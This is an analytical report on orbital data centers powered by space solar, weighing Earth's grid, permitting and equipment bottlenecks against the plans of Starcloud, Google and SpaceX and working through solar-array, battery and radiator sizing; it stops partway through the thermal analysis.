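# Orbital data centers powered by space solar as a way around power limits on Earth

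## What an orbital data center is and which power limits it would avoid

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that mainly does computing for users on Earth. It carries AI chips like those in a data center on the ground, powers them with its own solar panels, and radiates the waste heat into space. Nothing now in orbit is close to the size of an ordinary data center. The startup Starcloud flew a 60 kg test satellite with one Nvidia AI chip in 2025, and Google and SpaceX have announced plans for far larger systems.

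Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study from a research group that works on AI strategy, treats cheap and nearly constant sunlight as the main argument for orbit, and slow permits and grid connections on Earth as a further one. For a company that needs computing soon, avoiding those delays may well matter more, since power that costs somewhat more but arrives three years earlier can be the better buy. The strength of that argument depends on what delays new power on the ground and how much of that delay a satellite would avoid.

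### What a data center does with electricity

A data center is a building full of computers, stacked in cabinets called racks. In an AI data center, most of them hold specialized chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nearly all the power those chips draw becomes heat, so the building also needs pumps, fans and chillers. Forethought estimates that Google and Meta, two of the most efficient operators, use roughly 7 to 10% of their electricity for cooling. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and by 2027 a single refrigerator-sized rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

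Developers describe the largest AI sites in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. Nvidia's H100, the chip on Starcloud's test satellite, is rated at 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. A gigawatt therefore runs about 700,000 of them. Newer chips each draw more power, so a gigawatt runs fewer of them but supports more computing. The hardware for one gigawatt costs about $25.6 billion in Forethought's model. In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett (2026) puts the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which will train models for OpenAI, at 1.2 GW, as much as 313,000 median American homes at peak.

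Data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 in 2030. In average power, that is a rise from 55 GW to 108 GW, or about 11 GW a year. Gillett cites a steeper projection, from the research group Epoch AI and an energy research institute, in which AI alone reaches 100 GW in 2030 if it keeps growing at its 2025 rate. Part of the gap comes from comparing installed capacity with average use, and part from the IEA's view that bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term paths less likely. Under either projection, an orbital program would have to add several gigawatts a year to make a visible difference to the total.

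The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, by running vast amounts of data through many tightly linked chips. In the largest training runs, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step before any of them can continue, so the connections matter as much as the chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Each request is independent of the others, and a fairly small group of chips can handle it. Connections between satellites carry much less data than connections between racks in the same building, so Forethought regards inference as well suited to orbit and training as much harder to do there.

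### Why power holds up new sites on Earth

Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to where they need it. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, according to which power to data centers has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and US grid capacity by 2%. The 19% figure looks too high for the whole period, because it compounds to a 77-fold increase over 25 years. It fits the recent past better. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centers could take as much as 12% of US electricity in 2028, up from 1.9% in 2018, which means their share would grow by about 20% a year.

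Delay starts with the connection queue. Before a power plant or a very large customer can join the grid, the operator has to study whether the lines can handle it and what upgrades they need. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) cites a Berkeley Lab count of about 2,061 GW of power plants and batteries waiting for a US connection, and developers have built only 13% of what entered the queue between 2000 and 2020. The trade association Advanced Energy United (2026) puts the median time in the queue at 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005. These waits apply to power suppliers, but they hurt data centers indirectly by keeping new generation off the grid. Developers also withdrew more than 750 GW of requests from the queue in 2025, according to Berkeley Lab data reported by the American Public Power Association, and the lab thinks reforms to the process may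 have played a part.

Data centers wait in a separate interconnection queue for large customers. In Texas, requests in that queue totaled 438 GW in June 2026, almost 90% of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August, the estimate had reached 474 GW, and Governor Greg Abbott had called for an audit of every data center in the queue, which delayed the first round of reviews (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The August estimate is more than five times the record peak demand on the whole Texas grid, which was 91.1 GW in July 2026.

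Most of those requests will never become buildings. Nexithon Technologies reports that Oncor, the Dallas utility, holds 293 GW of data center requests and another 19 GW from industry, but submitted only 45 GW to the state's new screening process. The grid operator has so far provisionally classed 24 GW of that as base load. The queues therefore overstate real demand several times over, but developers with real projects still have to wait in them. Grid queues run to five years in many US regions, according to Forethought. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to overrun their developers' one-to-two-year schedules.

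Equipment is scarce as well. A transformer takes two to three years to arrive, and a gas turbine can take about five. The IEA found that turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, so a company that tries to avoid the grid by burning gas on site may have to wait for a turbine instead. Howden estimates that data centers would need up to 110 GW of off-grid power by 2030 to keep their share of US grid capacity at its 2025 level of about 5%, which it considers unlikely. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, adds that a shortage of skilled labor threatens even projects backed by big technology companies.

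A site on the ground also needs permits from several layers of government, and each new site has to start the process over. Neighbors have learned to use this process to oppose projects. An industry tracker cited by Forethought estimated that local resistance had blocked or delayed over $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and backed a restriction or a ban in all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centers. In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, McCauley (2026) counted 46 results that limit development and one that favors it for the year up to November 13, with four more votes due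 in December.

Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the November measures, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, and the complaints were about utility bills, water and air pollution. The complaint about bills has some support in a Cornell University study, reported by Arshad, which estimated that data centers raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20% in the southern Bay Area in 2025, and that across four grids they paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in the summer of 2026, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area.

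These were local votes, some in very small places. Greenwood (2026) reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the one exception, Harwood, North Dakota, rejected stricter reviews of large projects by 325 votes to 105, and that its mayor objected to treating even that vote as a simple referendum on data centers. Forty towns cannot stop a national buildout, because developers can go elsewhere, but they reduce the number of available sites and make any schedule that depends on local consent less certain.

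A satellite with its own solar panels needs no grid connection or gas turbine, and it doesn't depend on a vote in a state such as Ohio. It still needs investors and chips, and the IEA expects the shortage of the high-bandwidth memory used in those chips to last at least until the end of 2027. It also needs a rocket launch and licences from a few federal agencies instead of permits from many towns.

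### Low Earth orbit and the line between day and night

Low Earth orbit extends to an altitude of about 2,000 km, and most plans for orbital data centers use 500 to 1,000 km. A satellite in that range circles Earth in roughly an hour and a half. In many orbits, it spends about a third of that time in Earth's shadow, where its solar panels produce no power and it must run on batteries.

The dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit largely avoids this. It passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, so the satellite always has the Sun off to one side. To stay on that line as Earth moves around the Sun, the orbit has to turn by just under one degree a day. The pull of Earth's slight bulge at the equator turns a tilted orbit at this rate if the tilt is right for the orbit's height. At lower heights, some short eclipses remain for part of the year. A panel in this orbit still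 produces 3 to 5 times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the ground, by Forethought's estimate, because it is almost always in sunlight, with no weather or air in the way.

### Why these plans send down data and not power

Collecting sunlight in space is an old idea. Isaac Asimov used it in fiction in the 1940s, and in 1968 the engineer Peter Glaser proposed satellites that would turn sunlight into electricity, convert the electricity to microwaves and beam them to antennas on the ground. The trouble is largely one of size. A beam spreads as it travels, and the spot it makes on the ground has a width of about

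2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the transmitter.

A satellite 36,000 km up stays above one point on the equator. If it sends power down as 12 cm microwaves from an antenna 1 km wide, the beam is more than 10 km across when it reaches the ground, and the receiving station has to be about as large. Each conversion also loses power, and the remaining power has to compete with ordinary electricity on price.

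An orbital data center uses power where it collects it, so it needs no transmitter, beam or receiving field. It only has to exchange requests and answers with the ground, and a page of text takes only a few kilobytes. Computing is also worth much more than the electricity it uses. At $25.6 billion per gigawatt, hardware that runs at full power for five years costs about 58 cents per kilowatt-hour consumed, excluding the electricity itself. A buyer spending that much on hardware can accept expensive power if it comes sooner, but an electric utility cannot. However, because electricity is a modest part of the cost of AI computing, free sunlight is a weak reason to expect orbital computing to be cheap.

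### AI takeoff and the speed of building

An AI takeoff is a period of months or a few years in which AI speeds up its own development and capabilities rise far faster than before. AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Both the systems and their experiments run on chips, so demand for computing could jump just when there is least time to build. If a takeoff lasted two years, a data center that joined a five-year grid queue on the first day would get power three years after the takeoff ended. Orbital data centers face the same time limit, since someone has to build the rockets and satellite factories first. Forethought forecasts that orbital data centers are unlikely to hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but it explicitly assumes that no such transformation happens.

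### What a plan has to show

A plan that claims to relieve power limits on Earth must pass eight tests. The first three check whether the satellites work and can do the computing people want, and the other five check whether working satellites would matter.

1. Power and heat: the solar panels must feed the chips, and the radiators, panels that emit infrared light, must cool them. The useful measure is mass per kilowatt, the satellite's total mass divided by the power it supplies to computing.
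2. Chip survival: the chips must run for years under radiation, with nobody there to replace the ones that fail.
3. Links: data must move fast enough between satellites, and to and from the ground, for the work in question.
4. Launch cost: the price of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit must fall a long way from its present level.
5. Total cost: everything together, replacements included, must come close to what the same computing costs on the ground.
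6. Building rate: factories and rockets must put up gigawatts each year, where today's satellites carry kilowatts.
7. Outside limits: regulators must license the launches and the orbits, and the satellites must cope with collisions and possible attack without doing unacceptable harm to the atmosphere.
8. Timing: all of this must happen before the need has passed, and sooner than companies can build off-grid power on Earth.

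## The plans of Starcloud, Google, SpaceX and others, and what has flown

How hard each of the eight tests is depends on the design. A company that puts all its chips in one giant spacecraft can link them easily, but it has to build the spacecraft in orbit. Spreading the chips over thousands of small satellites lets the company build each satellite in a factory, but the connections between them are much slower. The published plans include both designs and one in between.

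### One large structure, a tight cluster or a spread-out constellation

Rockets would carry up modules full of computers, and robots or astronauts would attach them to a shared solar array and radiator, perhaps kilometers across, to form a single large structure. The chips could then exchange data over short cables, as they do in a building, which large training runs need. The difficulty is building it. The largest object anyone has assembled in orbit, the International Space Station, is 109 m long, weighs about 420 tonnes and took more than a decade to put together. Its original solar arrays supply roughly 100 kW, a ten-thousandth of a gigawatt.

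A tight cluster needs no assembly. Complete satellites fly a few hundred meters apart and pass data to one another by laser. At that distance, laser links can carry far more data than those on current satellites, so the cluster might act as one machine. But the satellites have to hold their positions for years without colliding.

In a spread-out constellation, each satellite is a small data center, possibly hundreds of kilometers from the next. It answers requests and sends the results down, mostly on its own. If a satellite breaks, the operator loses only its share of the computing, and the manufacturer can improve the design from one batch to the next. But a job that needs more chips than one satellite holds has to use the slow links between satellites, so the design is mainly for inference.

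*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google's plan, argues against a single large structure. Such a structure would be far too large for any existing or planned rocket to carry in one piece, it would have trouble dodging debris, and its framework would add mass. The paper concedes that it would place lower demands on the links between satellites. The need for assembly in orbit seems the most serious objection, because a plan that relies on robots to build the structure can't start until somebody has such robots working there. None of the three main companies, including the one that first proposed a large structure, plans to build one as its next step.

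### Starcloud

Ezra Feilden, Adi Oltean and Philip Johnston founded Starcloud in January 2024 under the name Lumen Orbit. Their September 2024 white paper, *Why we should train AI in space*, outlines a 5 GW data center with a solar array about 4 km on each side. The computers would sit in container-like modules of roughly 40 MW each, so the data center would need about 125 modules.

The white paper's budget for one 40 MW module assumes that a single flight of Starship, the very large rocket that SpaceX is developing, carries the computers, solar array and radiators together. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June 2026 prospectus for its stock offering, lists a design payload of 100 tonnes for the current version of Starship. That would allow 2.5 kg per kilowatt, a quarter of the 10 kg/kW that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has set as a goal. Even the 200 tonnes that SpaceX hopes for from later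 versions would allow only 5 kg/kW. At 10 kg/kW, the same hardware would take four flights of the current version.

Starcloud-1, a 60 kg test satellite with one Nvidia H100, is much smaller than what the company plans to build. It reached orbit in November 2025. In December the company used it to run Gemma, a small open language model from Google. It also trained a very small model on the works of Shakespeare with nanoGPT, a compact training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026) describes this as the first AI training run in orbit.

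The flight showed that a chip made for ground data centers can survive a launch and do useful work in a vacuum, which was not certain beforehand. But a single chip needs no network, and on the ground it can train a model of that kind in minutes. The run therefore provides little evidence about training large models in orbit.

Starcloud raised $170 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.1 billion, and another $250 million in August at $2.3 billion. The investment firm Manhattan West led the August round, and Nvidia and Cisco's investment arm took part. Including earlier funding, the company, which has about 35 employees, has now raised about $450 million. At the $25.6 billion per gigawatt that Forethought uses for hardware on the ground, that would buy the computers for only about 18 MW, with nothing left for satellites or launches.

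The next satellite, Starcloud-2, is due in 2027 with AI chips, storage and a data backup module. Starcloud intends to use it for training and inference, and to analyze sensor readings in orbit so that only the results have to be sent to the ground. It also plans to include chips for bitcoin mining, which needs almost no data from the ground. In October 2025 the cloud company Crusoe announced that it would offer its service on a Starcloud satellite due in late 2026, so the date may have slipped a little.

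Starcloud-3 comes next, with 200 kW for its chips and cooling equipment, and Starcloud is already building production lines for it. The company's long-term goal, according to Deutscher, is 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 GW, an average of 227 kW each. Satellites of that power would be about the size of Starcloud-3, so the company has in effect moved from a single structure to a constellation, at least for its first gigawatts. It still plans a large structure, Starcloud-4, which is a cylinder of computing modules attached to a huge solar array. Deutscher gives the array's area as 2.5 square miles but probably meant 2.5 miles on each side, which would match the 4 km in the white paper.

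Starcloud depends heavily on SpaceX, a competitor. SpaceX is reportedly its launch partner, and in May 2026 Starcloud ordered SpaceX laser terminals for its next 25 satellites. Starcloud's cost claims also depend on what SpaceX or another launch provider will charge.

### Google's Suncatcher

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. Its satellites would carry TPUs (tensor processing units, the AI chips Google designs for its data centers) in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues work through the example of a cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of 1 km, at an average altitude of 650 km. Neighboring satellites stay roughly 100 to 200 m apart.

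Google has left the size of each satellite and the number of TPUs on it to later engineering and economic choices, so the power per satellite is not fixed. If each supplied 120 kW, the figure SpaceX gives for its own design, all 81 would supply 9.7 MW, less than 1% of the power of the Stargate campus in Abilene. It would take about 100 such clusters to reach a gigawatt. Google's researchers write of eventually having terawatts of computing in the dawn-dusk band, but their intermediate aim is a system in space that performs roughly as well as a data center on the ground.

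Google treats the project as a research "moonshot" and compares its step-by-step approach to the company's work on self-driving cars and quantum computers. Google funds the project internally, so outsiders can't use a funding round to judge the plan. Its results so far come from ground tests, in which it exposed its chips to a proton beam and sent data by laser across a laboratory bench.

Google and Planet, a company that operates Earth-imaging satellites, plan to launch two prototypes by early 2027 in the project's first flight. The prototypes are meant to show how TPUs behave in orbit and whether a laser link between satellites can support a shared AI task. A flight of two satellites can't show that 81 will fly safely within a kilometer of a common center, which is the most unusual part of the design.

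Suncatcher also has the longest timeline of the main plans. Its economic case depends on a launch price that Google's researchers don't expect until around the mid-2030s. It may be the best way to do large training runs in orbit, but Google isn't proposing it as a solution to a power shortage this decade.

### SpaceX's Starmind

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, for permission to launch up to one million data center satellites. In February it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, including its large data centers on the ground. *Another 'Star' is born* (Wall, 2026) reported that the constellation was named Starmind in June. The FCC approved the request on November 25.

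SpaceX's first design, AI1, has a computing platform flanked by two large solar arrays and radiators, and would at first supply an average of about 120 kW for computing, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026). *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives a width of 70 to 75 m and orbital altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km. Each AI1 would have about as much power as the International Space Station's original solar arrays. SpaceX wants to mass-produce it at a new factory in Bastrop, Texas.

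SpaceX has not given a firm mass for AI1, and the mass strongly affects the number of launches needed. A 120 kW satellite would weigh 1.2 tonnes at Musk's goal of 10 kg/kW. It would weigh 2.4 tonnes at 20 kg/kW, roughly the figure for the Starlink V2 mini, the internet satellite that SpaceX now launches in large numbers. It would weigh 4.8 tonnes at 40 kg/kW, the figure implied by Forethought's more cautious launch figures.

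Nvidia (2026) announced in August that the first Starmind satellite would use an adapted version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet that links 72 of its newest AI chips. On December 1 Nvidia presented that version, designed with SpaceX, as Kyber Galaxy. If the satellite's 120 kW feeds one Kyber Galaxy, each chip gets about 1.7 kW, including its share of the other electronics. One satellite would then be equivalent to one cabinet on the ground, and a gigawatt data center has thousands of cabinets.

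Nvidia aims to make Kyber Galaxy a third as heavy and a third as large as the cabinet on the ground, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). These targets don't include the solar arrays, radiators and communications equipment. An earlier Nvidia cabinet with 72 chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes, and a third of that is a little under half a tonne. If Kyber Galaxy weighs about that much, it will use nearly 40% of the mass allowed for a 10 kg/kW satellite, leaving about 700 kg for everything else. Nvidia also projects up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion low-precision calculations a second. As GeekRadar points out, that is a peak figure from the seller, and a satellite that can't shed heat fast enough would have to slow its chips down.

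SpaceX's target for the first launch moved earlier during 2026. In its June prospectus, the company expected to begin deploying its computing satellites "as early as 2028." On September 10 its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told a Goldman Sachs conference that it was aiming for 2027. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* narrows this to late 2027, and Nvidia repeated the 2027 target in December. Both dates can be right if 2027 is for a first satellite and 2028 is for the start of regular deployment. A first satellite may not need Starship. SpaceX's established Falcon 9 rocket can lift about 23 tonnes, enough for an AI1 in any of the three mass cases, but the satellite would also have to fold up small enough to fit.

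In the long term, SpaceX's one million satellites, at 120 kW each, would supply 120 GW, more than the 108 GW that the IEA expects all the world's data centers to draw on average in 2030. At Forethought's price, the computing hardware alone would cost about $3 trillion. SpaceX's prospectus also describes deploying 100 GW every year, with satellites that provide over 100 kW per tonne, equivalent to Musk's 10 kg/kW. The company estimates that this would take about a million tonnes of cargo and thousands of launches a year. With satellites of AI1's size, SpaceX would reach its limit of one million in about 14 months, so the goal implies either much larger satellites later or another license.

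### How SpaceX describes its own risks

SpaceX warned investors in its draft prospectus that its work on orbital computing is at an early stage, depends on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability," according to a passage quoted in The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasts this warning with Musk's remark at Davos in January that AI in space was a "no-brainer," achievable within two to three years.

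The warning is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. US securities law requires companies to list their risks, and a broad list protects them if investors later sue. The same sentence also covers industry on the Moon and between the planets, so it is not much of an engineering assessment of AI1. Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX writes that it has "already accomplished the key technical challenges" of turning internet satellites into computing satellites, and then that "significant work remains," so readers can cite it in support of almost any view of the project.

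SpaceX is the company most confident about orbit, but its spending and plans show that it still expects to do nearly all its computing on the ground over the next few years. Its AI division invested $12.7 billion in 2025, including the period before SpaceX bought it, and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. The division's existing data centers, which provide about 1 GW, are all on the ground. Griessel reports that SpaceX wants 5 to 10 GW of capacity on the ground by 2027, the same year it hopes to fly its first AI1 satellite. Matching that capacity in orbit would take roughly 42,000 to 83,000 AI1 satellites.

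SpaceX should be able to afford a trial, though. The computing hardware for one AI1 would cost about $3 million at Forethought's price, or $300 million for a hundred satellites. Starlink and SpaceX's other communications services made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. SpaceX as a whole made an operating loss of $2.6 billion that year, largely because of AI, but a pilot fleet would add little to its existing spending.

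### China, Blue Origin and Nvidia's other customers

A Chinese program reached orbit before Starcloud. In May 2025 the research institute Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which they want to expand to about 2,800. The 12 satellites are linked by laser and can together perform about 5 quadrillion operations a second, comparable to two or three H100 chips at similar precision. They mainly process data that satellites collect, so that less raw data has to be sent to the ground. This is useful for Earth observation but doesn't help a company that can't get power to run a chatbot, and the constellation is at most a borderline orbital data center by the definition used here.

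The Next Web also lists Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, among SpaceX's competitors in orbital computing. Blue Origin has only announced its plan, Project Sunrise, so far. Its advantage over Starcloud is that it has its own large rocket, New Glenn, and does not need to buy launches from a competitor.

Nvidia sells to several of these companies. In March 2026 Nvidia (2026) introduced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a smaller computer for spacecraft, and said that its chip delivers up to 25 times the AI computing of an H100. It named Starcloud, Planet and four other companies as users of its space products. Kyber Galaxy is also meant as a design that other satellite makers can build from. Nvidia's interest shows that it expects some demand, and its engineers may solve problems that a startup could not. But that interest is weak evidence that orbital computing will be profitable, since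 Nvidia earns money on the chips whether or not the satellites make a profit.

### Demonstrated, funded and announced

The table lists what each of the three main companies has working in orbit, the next step it is funding, and the goals it has only announced.

| | Starcloud | Google Suncatcher | SpaceX Starmind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Constellation first, one large structure later | Tight clusters linked by laser | Spread-out constellation |
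| Power per satellite | 0.7 kW chip flown; 200 kW planned for Starcloud-3 | Not fixed | About 120 kW on average for AI1 |
| Orbit | Low Earth orbit, in near-constant sunlight | Dawn-dusk sun-synchronous, about 650 km | 500 to 1,002 km, including sun-synchronous orbits |
| Demonstrated by December 2026 | One 60 kg satellite with one H100 | Ground tests only | No computing satellite, but about 9,600 Starlink satellites |
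| Funded next step | Starcloud-2, 2027 | Two prototypes with Planet, by early 2027 | First AI1, late 2027 |
| Source of money | About $450 million from investors | Google's own research spending | SpaceX's own revenue and investors |
| Announced goal | 88,000 satellites, 20 GW | Terawatts in the long run | Up to 1 million satellites; 100 GW a year |

AI1 would have roughly 170 times the power of the chip on Starcloud-1, and nobody has yet flown a satellite that uses anything close to AI1's 120 kW for computing and gets rid of the heat. A gigawatt would take about 8,300 such satellites. SpaceX already operates more satellites than that, but they are much smaller. Its experience with them is better evidence that it can manufacture and steer a large fleet than that a satellite of AI1's size will work.

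In *Starmind*, satellite industry analyst Canales (2026) thinks the evidence supports a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, but not hundreds of thousands of satellites. Canales discloses having worked for Viasat, a competitor that asked the FCC to refuse the license. The judgment is still reasonable given the current hardware. By December 1 Starship had reached orbit twice, and Musk himself says large-scale deployment depends on full reuse, which means recovering and reflying both rocket stages.

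The other plans also rely on Starship. Starcloud buys its launches and laser terminals from SpaceX, and Google's cost estimates assume that Starship, or a similar rocket, will become cheap. Starcloud and SpaceX both use Nvidia's chips. A long delay to Starship would set back all three companies, so the number of firms with a plan is a poor guide to the chance that at least one will succeed.

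## Sizing the solar arrays and radiators

The more computing a satellite does, the larger its solar arrays and radiators must be, because the computers need power and turn nearly all of it into heat. Together, the arrays and radiators can make up more than half of the satellite's launch mass. A satellite that supplies 100 kW to its computers is a useful example because it keeps the arithmetic simple and is a little smaller than SpaceX's AI1.

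### From sunlight to 100 kW

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces the Sun. Forethought assumes silicon cells that turn 20% of this into electricity, which would give 272 W/m². Real arrays yield less because the cells don't cover the whole panel, they lose efficiency as they warm up, and some power is lost in the wiring and electronics. Forethought worked backward from the specifications of Starlink V3, SpaceX's next internet satellite, and found that the satellite's array delivers 72% of the ideal figure, or 196 W/m². For a hypothetical lighter array, Forethought assumes 83%, or 225 W/m².

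The array has to be larger than 100 kW for two reasons. Short eclipses interrupt the sunlight for part of the year, so Forethought uses a capacity factor of 95%. The cells also wear out, because energetic particles gradually damage the silicon. Forethought assumes that they lose 8% of their remaining output each year, which leaves 0.92⁵, or 65.9%, after five years. An array that must still supply 100 kW at that point has to start with

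100 kW ÷ 0.95 ÷ 0.659 = 160 kW.

That takes 814 m² of Starlink-type panels, about the area of three tennis courts, or 709 m² of the lighter ones. The figures here leave out the power needed for pumps, pointing and laser links, which would add several percent to the size of both the arrays and the radiators.

The 8% is the least certain number in this calculation. Forethought supports it with data from small satellites with very little protective glass, whose silicon cells lost 10 to 15% of their output in the first six months at an altitude of about 500 km. At that rate, they would lose 19 to 28% a year, so the assumption only holds if the damage slows down or better glass prevents some of it. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a sizing study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses a more optimistic range, with arrays keeping 75 to 95% of their output to the end of the mission.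 At 75%, the array would have to start at 140 kW.

Triple-junction cells perform better than silicon because they stack three semiconductors to capture more of the spectrum, and those on China's Gaofen-3 satellite degraded by only about 0.18% a year. But they cost $50 to $100 per watt, against 20 to 50 cents for silicon, according to Forethought. An array of them for this satellite would cost over $5 million, roughly twice as much as the computers it powers. Since the chips will be out of date in about five years anyway, buying cheap silicon cells and launching extra ones makes more sense.

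SpaceX seems to have made a similar adjustment to AI1. In June, Quartz (2026) reported 150 kW of solar panels with an output of 250 W/m², which implies an area of about 600 m². If the cells lost 8% of their output a year, that array would drop below AI1's average computing load of 120 kW in under three years. In October, Musk announced panels of more than 250 kW per satellite, according to a Russian technology site (Jin, 2026). At the same rate of loss, a 250 kW array would still produce about 165 kW after five years. But Jin also lists a higher average load of 160 to 210 kW, so SpaceX may intend to use some of the extra power for more computing.

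### Eclipses and batteries

Turyshev gives a standard approximation for the length of an eclipse. For a circular orbit of radius r, let β be the angle between the Sun's direction and the plane of the orbit, and let R be Earth's radius. The satellite is then in shadow for a fraction φ/180° of each orbit, where

cos φ = √(1 − (R/r)²) ÷ cos β.

The satellite avoids eclipse when sin β is greater than R/r, which at 600 km means a β above 66°. In a dawn-dusk orbit at that height, β stays above 66° for about nine months of the year. Around one of the solstices, the tilt of Earth's axis lowers β to about 59°, and the eclipses lengthen to about 20 minutes of each 97-minute orbit. Over a year, the satellite loses about 4% of its sunlight, so Forethought's figure of 95% is reasonable.

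A capacity factor only describes average output, and even a larger array produces no power in the dark, so the chips need batteries during eclipses. Supplying 100 kW through a 20-minute eclipse takes about 34 kWh. If the cells store 200 Wh/kg, discharge by at most half each cycle and keep 80% of their capacity at the end of the mission, all within Turyshev's ranges, the batteries would weigh about 430 kg, or 4.3 kg/kW. In the worst weeks for eclipses, the panels would also need about 30% more output to recharge them.

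The cheaper choice is to slow or pause the chips during eclipses, which loses about 4% of the year's computing. Forethought's array masses include no batteries, so they fit a satellite that does this. An operator who can't accept pauses could fly higher instead. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses an altitude of about 1,600 km, where a dawn-dusk orbit has no eclipses but radiation is higher and launch is harder.

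### Why one estimate is 8 times and another 3 to 5

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that a panel in the right orbit receives up to 8 times as much solar energy per year as a panel at mid-latitudes on Earth. Forethought puts the figure at 3 to 5 times. The gap comes from different estimates of how much energy a panel receives on the ground, since the two sources agree on the amount in orbit.

In constant sunlight, a square meter in orbit receives 1,361 W, or about 11,900 kWh a year. Level ground in a fairly cloudy temperate region typically receives about an eighth of that, 1,490 kWh a year or an average of 170 W. Forethought instead compares orbit with a good solar site, where panels have a capacity factor of 28 to 32%. Ratings on the ground assume sunlight of 1,000 W/m², so those panels collect the equivalent of 280 to 320 W/m² around the clock. A panel in orbit with a capacity factor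 of 95% collects 1,293 W/m², or 4.0 to 4.6 times as much.

The lower figure is the right one for judging a plan, since a developer who wanted to run a data center on solar power would build it somewhere sunny. It still slightly overstates orbit's advantage, because it compares new panels. Silicon panels in orbit that lose 8% a year average 82% of their initial output over five years, while panels on the ground degrade much more slowly. Accounting for this difference reduces orbit's advantage to a factor of between 3.3 and 3.8.

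### How much heat a panel can radiate

In a vacuum, a satellite can shed heat continuously only by emitting infrared light. Under the Stefan-Boltzmann law, each square meter of a surface emits εσT⁴ watts. T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is the emissivity, the ratio of the surface's emission to that of a perfect emitter at the same temperature.

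A flat radiator emits from both faces. It also absorbs sunlight, sunlight reflected from Earth, and Earth's own infrared. Forethought calculates the net heat that one square meter of panel can remove as

2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(0.3S + σT_E⁴).

S is the intensity of sunlight, which Forethought rounds to 1,366 W/m² in this calculation, and α is the share of sunlight that the surface absorbs. A good white paint has an α of 0.09 and an ε of 0.92. F, about 0.25, measures how much of the panel's view Earth fills. Earth reflects 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, and T_E is Earth's effective temperature, 253 K.

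At 20°C, the panel emits 770 W/m² and absorbs 137, so it removes a net 633 W/m² of heat. At 40°C, it emits 1,003 and removes 866. The 100 kW satellite needs 158 m² of radiator at 20°C or 115 m² at 40°C, which is less than a fifth of its solar array's area.

The last term of the formula is wrong because it assumes that white paint absorbs only 9% of Earth's infrared. The paint reflects most visible light but is nearly black in the infrared. A surface absorbs each wavelength as well as it emits it, and Earth and the radiator emit at similar wavelengths, so the paint absorbs 92% of Earth's infrared. With Forethought's other values, the term is 53 W/m² instead of 5. The net figures fall to 585 and 818 W/m², and the areas rise to 171 and 122 m².

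Forethought also counts radiation from Earth on only one face. If the panel stands upright in orbit, both faces receive about the same amount, and the net figures fall further, to 522 and 755 W/m². This may overstate the effect, because *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) gives a smaller infrared load at 600 km, about 34 W/m² on a single face.

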